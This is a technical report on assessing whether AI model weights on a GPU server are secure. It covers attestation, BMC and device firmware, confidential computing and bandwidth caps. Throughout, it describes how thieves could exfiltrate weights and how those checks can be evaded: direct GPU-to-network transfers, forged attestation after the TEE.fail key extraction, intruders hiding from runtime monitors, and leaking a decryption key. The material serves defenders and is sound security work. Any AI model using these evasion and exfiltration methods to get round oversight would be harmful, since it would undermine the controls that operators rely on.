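| --- | --- |
| IOMMU off | All host memory |
| Pass-through for the host (`iommu=pt`) | All host memory |
| Translation with delayed removal of entries | Current buffers and, briefly, buffers the kernel has just taken back |
| Translation with immediate removal | Current buffers |
| Device assigned to a virtual machine | Usually all of that virtual machine's memory |

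The term "pass-through" is confusing because it has two meanings. Passing a device through to a virtual machine keeps the IOMMU's restrictions and confines the device to that machine's memory. The Linux pass-through setting, `iommu=pt`, removes the restrictions for devices that the host itself uses. Operators often choose this setting on GPU servers for speed, and the kernel log may still show the IOMMU as on. A verifier can reject a node whose measured kernel command line contains `iommu=pt`.

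Moore notes that the host's IOMMU settings can also block a malicious BMC's access to host memory, but that a hypervisor's mappings may still expose the memory of its virtual machines.

Some devices keep their own cache of translated addresses, a feature called ATS, and mark their requests as already translated. The IOMMU normally accepts this mark, so malicious firmware could use the mark to reach memory outside the device's buffers. An operator who doesn't need ATS can turn it off.

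### Transfers between GPUs and network cards

GPUDirect RDMA is NVIDIA's name for direct transfers between GPUs and network cards. A job registers part of the GPU's memory with the network card, which can then send the contents to another machine. The data does not pass through host memory or the kernel's network code, so the host's firewall cannot block it and ordinary packet-capture tools do not record it.

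This can be very fast. Suppose the example node has a 400 Gbit/s card for each GPU. Each GPU holds 125 GB of weights, or 1,000 gigabits:

```
1,000 gigabits / 400 gigabits per second = 2.5 seconds
```

With all eight cards sending in parallel, the full 1 TB could leave the node in 2.5 seconds. The thief would need another machine on the same fast network that could receive and store the data at that rate. These networks often have no direct route to the internet, so moving the weights out from the second machine may be the slower step. Limits and alarms on the network switches apply to both transfers, even if the thief controls the node's kernel.

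When a GPU and a network card share a PCI Express switch and the operator has turned off ACS, requests can go straight from one device to the other without passing through the IOMMU. Malicious firmware on the network card could then read whatever memory the GPU exposes on the bus. Turning ACS on can send the requests through the IOMMU, but this slows the transfers. The slowdown is easier to accept on a node that serves a model by itself than on one that trains with hundreds of others.

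### Asking devices for signed measurements

A verifier can get evidence about device firmware if the device has its own identity key. The common protocol is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard. The host or the BMC usually asks the questions:

1. It requests the device's certificate and checks that a known manufacturer issued it.
2. It sends a nonce and requests the device's measurements.
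3. The device returns hashes of its firmware and settings, signed together with the nonce.
4. A verifier compares the hashes with reference values from the manufacturer.

Some newer servers query devices about their firmware during start-up and record the answers in the TPM. The boot PCRs then cover the devices' own firmware, and the operator should confirm that the event log contains these entries for every card. The Keylime project expects hardware authentication to become more common as manufacturers adopt SPDM, but Keylime itself checks only evidence from the TPM and from the boot and IMA logs.

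Device measurements can also miss a compromise that happens at runtime. A device may return hashes calculated at its last reset, which would not reveal that an intruder has since exploited a bug in its packet handling. A device can declare that it recalculates its measurements for each request, but this helps only if a protected part of the chip does the calculation, because compromised firmware could return the old hash.

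The time since boot can also be longer for the BMC than for the host, because restarting Linux normally leaves the BMC running. Moore notes that only disconnecting the power stops it. The example node's BMC could have been running for months before Monday.

Several related technologies improve the measurement at start-up:

- **Caliptra** is an open design for a root of trust inside a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU. It measures the chip's firmware as it loads and keeps an identity key that the firmware cannot read. A bug that an attacker exploits later does not change the measurement.
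- **NIST SP 800-193** is a US guideline for protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting corruption and recovering a good copy. Server makers often use a separate chip to check the BMC and host firmware before they start. A remote verifier learns the result only if the server also produces signed evidence.
- **NVIDIA's device attestation** returns a signed report on a GPU's firmware and configuration, mainly for use with its confidential-computing mode. It can show that the GPU is genuine and started approved firmware, but it does not list the GPU functions that a job has run since.

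Querying devices carries some risk. The BMC often talks to cards, power supplies and the GPU board over a shared management bus. In the firmware that Moore studied, the BMC did not authenticate these components or check the lengths given in their replies, so a false length could overflow its memory. A malicious card could therefore attack the BMC that queries it. A device's signature helps only if the BMC can safely handle the message before verifying the signature.

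### An order for inspecting the node

An assessor can begin with the BMC, because it can affect every other device and because many of its faults are simple to find:

1. **List the devices.** Record each device's model, serial number, firmware version and source of updates. Include the chip and firmware family of the BMC.
2. **Test the BMC's network from outside.** Try to reach the BMC from the internet, from an ordinary server and from a customer's container. The BMC should have a dedicated port on a separate network. Kerner warns that a BMC with a shared port can reappear on the server network after its settings reset.
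3. **Check logins and interfaces.** Each BMC needs its own password. Turn off IPMI if nothing uses it, then confirm this with a network test rather than the BMC's settings page. Disable or filter KCS.
4. **Compare versions with current advisories.** For Supermicro boards, look for the January 2026 fixes or later ones. For OpenBMC products, ask the vendor about the flaws that runZero disclosed in September.
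5. **Verify the firmware independently.** Request signed measurements where the hardware supports them. Otherwise, read the flash chips of a few nodes with external equipment and compare the contents with the vendor's image.
6. **Check memory isolation.** Read the `type` files under `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups`. The value `identity` means that the devices in that group can reach all host memory. Then ask whether ACS is on and which devices use ATS.
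7. **Review the logs.** The BMC should send its logs to another machine, as the node does with its IMA and lockdown messages.

The following signs justify a closer look:

| Sign | Malicious explanation | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The BMC's interface doesn't match its version number | An implant has faked an update | A failed or partial update |
| A new administrator account on the BMC | An intruder created it from the host or the network | A deployment tool created it |
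| A restart or virtual-media session that nobody requested | Someone is using the BMC to take over the host | Automatic maintenance |
| PCR 2 changes without a planned update | Someone has altered an option ROM | A technician replaced a card |
| IOMMU faults from one device | Its firmware is trying to reach other memory | A driver bug |
| A device stops returning signed measurements | Altered firmware cannot produce an approved answer | A bus fault or an incompatible update |
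| Large transfers on the management network | Someone is copying data through the BMC | A backup or a firmware roll-out |

If the evidence points to an implant, the operator should first isolate the node from both the server and management networks, then save the logs and copy the flash chips. Reinstalling Linux or replacing the disks does not change the BMC's firmware. An update through the BMC's own interface is not a reliable repair either, because the iLOBleed implant faked such updates. The operator has to rewrite the flash chip with external equipment or replace the board, and then change every password and key that the BMC stored.

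## Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim that weights are secure

Suppose the operator of the example node states on Thursday that the weights on it are secure. No single check tests that statement, so an assessor has to split it into parts and look for evidence of each. At least six things have to be true:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Who could still make it false | Remaining doubt |
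| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The quotes come from this machine | TPM certificate, and an inventory that links the TPM to the server | Someone with physical access, or someone who relays quotes from a clean machine | The inventory may be wrong |
| The machine booted approved software | Boot PCRs, event log, reference values | An attacker in the firmware or BMC | The first code may have recorded false hashes, and approved software may have known flaws |
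| Nothing has changed since | IMA list, dm-verity, lockdown, kernel inspection | An attacker in the kernel, or an ordinary account with a working exploit | Changes that exist only in memory |
| The devices run approved firmware | Signed device measurements, BMC checks | An attacker in the BMC or a network card | Most measurements describe the last reset |
| The node received the decryption key only after passing | Policy and logs of the service that holds the key | An administrator of that service | Copies of the key or the decrypted weights |
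| No permitted route lets the weights out | Account lists, storage logs, switch settings | An insider, or a thief with valid credentials | Theft may look like normal use |

The claim fails if any one part is false. If each part has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 12%. More evidence about Monday's boot therefore helps little if nobody has examined who can log in.

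### What a clean result changes

The fewer compromises a check would miss, the more a clean result lowers the estimated chance of compromise. The inputs below are assumptions for illustration, because nobody can count the compromises that every check has missed.

Suppose intruders have compromised 1% of 10,000 nodes like this one. Suppose also that 81% of compromises leave the boot evidence clean, 40% leave both the boot and runtime evidence clean, and healthy nodes never fail a check.

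| | Compromised nodes | Healthy nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any check | 100 | 9,900 |
| Pass boot attestation | 81 | 9,900 |
| Pass boot and runtime checks | 40 | 9,900 |

A node that passes boot attestation has an 81 in 9,981 chance of being compromised, or about 0.81%. If it also passes the runtime checks, the chance is 40 in 9,940, or about 0.40%. For a starting probability p and a miss rate m, the general formula is:

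```
P(compromised | clean) = p * m / (p * m + 1 - p)
```

The starting probability matters as much as the checks. If the node is a likely target and p is 10%, the same two results lower it to about 8.3% and 4.3%, respectively.

Repeating the same check does not lower the chance again. The 864 boot quotes between Monday and Thursday all have the same blind spots, so the chance is still 0.81% after the last one. Multiplying the miss rate by itself 864 times would wrongly put it below 1 in 10^80. Multiplying the miss rates of two different checks can also make the chance look too low, because an intruder who works only in memory may evade both.

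The miss rate also depends on the attacker. Gedela and Yaswanth's system caught four of six test attacks, but an attacker who has read their paper would choose one of the other two. Against someone who knows which checks the operator uses, m may be close to 100%, so a clean result adds almost no support to the claim that the weights are secure.

Assuming no false alarms has little effect on how to interpret a clean result, but it matters much more for a failed one. If 2% of healthy nodes fail after routine updates, 198 healthy nodes and 60 compromised ones raise an alarm, so only 23% of alarms come from compromised nodes.

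### Releasing and revoking the decryption key

An operator can encrypt the weights on disk and keep the key in a separate service that releases it only after the node passes attestation. This protects the weights if someone steals the disk or boots the node into an unapproved operating system.

Once the node has the key, it decrypts the weights into host memory and copies them to the GPUs. An intruder who takes over the model server on Thursday can read the decrypted weights without the key. Monday's clean boot justified releasing the key, but it does not protect the weights afterwards.

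*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) recommends revoking the keys as soon as a later check fails, and states that the workload then "effectively becomes inert". That is true of a workload that must request a key each time it opens a file. But a model server that already has 1 TB of decrypted weights in GPU memory can keep running after the keys are revoked, and an intruder can keep copying the weights.

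Revocation still has several uses:

- The node cannot get the key again after a restart.
- The node cannot decrypt other models or newer checkpoints, if each has its own key.
- A thief who has copied only the encrypted files cannot use the node's access to the key service to decrypt them.
- Other services can refuse the node. Spina and colleagues suggest tying each node's service credentials to its latest result and letting them last no more than two or three times the checking interval. On the example node, that is 10 to 15 minutes.

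If the intruder has copied the key, revoking it does not protect any encrypted copy of the weights that the intruder can reach. The operator can re-encrypt the copies it still holds with a new key, but not those that have already left its systems.

Notifying the key service is therefore not enough. The operator should also cut the node's network connections at the switch, save the evidence, and restart the node to clear its memory. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine instead of repairing it, and making the replacement pass every check before it receives a key.

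### Which attackers confidential computing removes

Confidential computing protects a running virtual machine from the computer that hosts it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the host from reading or changing it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends the protection to its GPUs. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the processor signs a report of what it contains.

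| Attacker | Effect of confidential computing |
| --- | --- |
| Root or kernel code on the host | Can stop the virtual machine but should not be able to read its memory |
| A neighbour who breaks into the hypervisor | The same |
| A BMC or network card with access to host memory | Should see only encrypted data, or data that the virtual machine chose to share |
| Someone who hijacks the model server | Can still read the weights |
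| Someone who exploits the kernel inside the virtual machine | Can still read the weights |
| An administrator with a login to the virtual machine | Can still read the weights |
| Someone who attaches equipment to the memory bus | May be able to extract keys |

This is a large improvement for a developer who rents the node, because the cloud provider's staff and software can no longer read the weights. It helps less against an attack that arrives through the model server. The kernel inside the virtual machine is still Linux, and a flaw such as Bad Epoll works there as it does on bare metal. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory against outsiders but decrypts it for any code that runs inside, including the intruder's.

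Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the host processor's TEE. An attacker who defeats the TEE can therefore undermine the GPU's protection too.

They also describe composition attacks, in which a compromised host leaks data by combining GPU operations that are each permitted on their own. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this. One proposal is for the GPU's firmware to check that operations run in an approved order. Another is to merge the operations into larger GPU programs and verify that these leak nothing, whether run alone or in combination. The second proposal does not need the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more complex.

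### TEE.fail and the memory-bus attacks

Three physical attacks on TEEs became public in 2025. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the first two as Wiretap and Battering RAM, which worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. The third, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail*, extended the method to current servers with DDR5.

Their device sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted traffic. They built it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system.

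The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can tell when a value repeats without decrypting it. Chuang and colleagues watched a signing operation this way and recovered the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation reports. The processor was fully patched and had Intel's highest trust status.

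With that key, an attacker can sign a report about a TEE that does not exist. The researchers also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads with no protection while passing the check. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature that AMD added to counter earlier attacks of this type.

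Intel replied that such physical attacks remain out of scope for its products. The researchers report that Intel told them a microcode update cannot fix the encryption. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and plans no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where the operator controls who can open a server. It is weaker for a developer who chose confidential computing to avoid having to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in several blockchain systems that let anyone join with their own hardware.

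For weights, the forged reports may matter more than reading the memory of one server. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief can buy one, extract its key at home, and request the decryption key for a TEE that does not exist, all without touching the example node. The operator can prevent this by listing the individual processors in its own data centres and rejecting all others, as the researchers recommend. This does not help if someone tampers with a processor on the list, so the operator still needs locks, cameras and inspections.

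### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, wrote the framework by Spina and colleagues with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. Version 0.9.6, a draft for public comment, appeared in May 2026. It addresses the runtime gap directly, by repeating the checks for as long as a protected machine runs. It sorts the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | Evidence | Possible results |
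| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Platform | Signed hardware report, boot measurements, minimum firmware versions, and a separate report from each GPU | Pass or fail |
| 2. Image | Container digests, software signatures, IMA measurements from start-up | Pass or fail |
| 3. Runtime | Hashes of important kernel tables, list of kernel modules, new IMA entries, programs started, network connections | Pass, alert or fail |

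A failure in any layer fails the whole machine and ends its access to keys. On an eight-GPU node, one failed GPU report fails the node. An alert without a failure notifies the operator but leaves access in place. Operators can use this alert-only setting to learn what normal behaviour looks like before enforcing it.

The overall result excludes any layer that the operator has not turned on, so a machine that checks only its hardware and firmware can pass with no runtime evidence. The framework requires the operator to publish which layers are active, and an assessor should read that list before treating a pass as evidence.

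The default interval for runtime checks is 60 seconds. The operator can change it but has to publish the value. The system treats a machine as failed if it stops reporting for twice the interval, or 120 seconds at the default. That is longer than the 80 seconds it takes to send 1 TB off the machine at 100 Gbit/s. The framework also recommends that an operator be able to demand an immediate check, for example after news of an exploit. Eight GPU reports every 60 seconds is 11,520 a day for each node, so Spina and colleagues advise testing the load in advance.

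The component that checks the evidence runs inside the TEE or next to it, and only its signed result leaves the machine. This keeps private data on the machine and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory over the network. The framework allows this component to run in a container beside the workload, but there it shares a kernel with the software it checks, and an intruder in that kernel could probably make it sign a false pass. The framework also allows it to run at a higher privilege level than the kernel, which is the better choice for valuable weights.

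**Controls for AI.** To avoid hashing huge files at every start, the framework protects weights with authenticated encryption, which detects altered data during decryption. Spina and colleagues call this equivalent to hashing. Unlike with hashing, however, anyone with the key can encrypt altered weights that pass the check, so the framework's separate control, a signature from the model's publisher, is still necessary. Neither control affects whether someone can copy the weights.

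Other controls hash the settings of a model's safety filters and restrict the outside data sources the model may consult. The control most relevant to theft is a profile of the model server's normal behaviour. If the server connects to an address not on the profile's list, the system can raise an alert or fail the machine. GPU makers do not yet offer standard data for a similar profile of GPU activity.

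Spina and colleagues are open about what the framework misses:

- Hashes of kernel tables do not reveal an intruder who attaches code through the kernel's own tracing features. An operator whose tool has this gap must disclose it.
- An intruder who stays within the normal profile raises no alert, and neither does data hidden inside permitted traffic.
- Attacks that change only data, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator, may leave no sign.
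- Physical attacks, undiscovered side channels and denial of service are out of scope.

The draft gives no detection rates and lists an open-source reference implementation as future work, so it cannot supply a measured value for the 40% in the example. Its strongest contribution may be the duty to disclose the interval, the active layers and the gaps in each tool, which lets a verifier judge how much evidence a pass provides.

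### Theft through permitted access

Checks on the node's software do not detect an insider or a thief with stolen credentials, so the assessor has to look at people and permissions for the sixth part of the claim.

A good start is to list every account, token and service that can read the complete weights, including those that reach the network storage without using the node. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to all of its weights. A researcher who only needs answers from the model can send it requests through an interface that cannot return the files. If the operator moves such accounts to that interface, a thief has fewer accounts that could be used to copy the weights.

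Some people will still need full access. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting and monitoring, based on what a person can access. They would require two people to approve critical operations on the most valuable models, so that one stolen credential is not enough to carry them out. They doubt that private vetting can stop the most capable states and leave open whether companies will need government help.

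Even a well-supported claim that weights are secure does not cover the knowledge of how to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that someone can pass on some training methods in a brief conversation.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A limit on outgoing traffic slows an insider or a thief with stolen credentials as much as it slows an intruder. RAND notes that the size of frontier weights, which reach terabytes, makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Thiergart and colleagues require every system that can read the weights to be inside an isolated network, called a Weight Enclave, with hardware at its boundary that caps the outgoing data rate.

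The second column of times assumes that the thief first compresses 16-bit weights to 4 bits each, which usually leaves a somewhat less accurate but still useful model:

| Limit | Time to send 1 TB | Time to send 250 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |

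A text model can work within a low limit. If the node produces 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second at four bytes each, its replies need only 0.32 Mbit/s before formatting or encryption. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before a reply leaves the enclave. A model that produces video needs far more bandwidth. They acknowledge that a limit only works when the weights are much larger than the normal output.

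The cap has to apply to the whole enclave. If 100 nodes have the same weights and each may send 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who controls all of them can send 1 TB in 22 hours. The cap also has to cover every exit, including the BMC's management network.

A limit on outbound bandwidth does not stop an intruder from sending out a small secret. A 256-bit decryption key takes less than a millisecond to send at 1 Mbit/s. If the operator keeps a backup of the weights outside the enclave, encrypted with the same key, an intruder can send out the key and take the weights from the backup. The backup should therefore use a key that the node never receives.

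The main drawback is for training across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues do not allow direct network links between Weight Enclaves, so any data transfer above the cap must be made on encrypted physical media. They concede that this may make distributed training infeasible and list it as an open question.

### RAND's security levels

Anyone who claims that weights are secure also needs to say which attacker they are secure against. RAND interviewed 32 experts for a report that sorts attackers by their resources. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes three of the levels. A system at SL1 can withstand amateurs. SL3 concerns criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 concerns a state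 that has made the system a priority target.

Attestation of one node cannot establish that an organisation meets any of these levels, because they describe the whole organisation's resistance to attack. For example, a perfect IMA list has no bearing on whether an employee would accept a bribe. Attestation can, however, support individual controls within a level.

According to SecurityWeek, RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that some of the necessary measures could take five years. One of these was hardware that decrypts weights for use but never releases them in readable form. Today's confidential computing is a step towards that, but TEE.fail shows that a cheap device can still defeat it.

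The *SL5 Standard*, a first draft from March 2026, aims to make the highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. It requires a network with no outside connections, guarded rooms, signed code on every AI chip, and chips that resist physical tampering. The example node would fall far short because it has a network connection, runs general-purpose Linux and compiles GPU code while running. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a US national effort to reach this level.

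The draft acknowledges help from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but it states that being named does not imply endorsement, so it is not a commitment by either company. An Anthropic white paper on confidential inference sets out design principles for serving a model while protecting users' data, the weights or both. Because these principles describe only what a system should do, an assessor would still need to know which attackers a developer has in mind, and to see attestation quotes, logs and test results from the nodes that actually serve the model, before crediting any developer with such protection.

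### One claim that holds and one that does not

Suppose the example node has passed every quote since Monday, and the operator has placed it behind a hardware limit of 1 Mbit/s. On Thursday at 09:00, the evidence supports this claim:

> The server that contains this TPM has not restarted since Monday. Its boot measurements match approved firmware, an approved bootloader and an approved kernel. The key service released the key only after checking them. Every entry in the node's IMA list since then matches the allowlist. At most 32.4 GB has left through the limited connection.

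The first four sentences depend on firmware that reports accurately, a correct inventory and an uncompromised key service. They describe the evidence and don't cover the running kernel. The last sentence is true even if an intruder controls that kernel, because the limit is enforced outside the node. Under that limit, at most 3.2% of the weights, or 13% of a copy compressed to 4 bits, can have left by that route.

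The same evidence does not support this claim:

> Nobody has copied the weights on this node.

Every quote from the example node would still have passed even if an intruder had hijacked the model server on Tuesday and copied all 1 TB to another machine behind the same limit, and a technician had carried that machine's disk out of the building on Wednesday.
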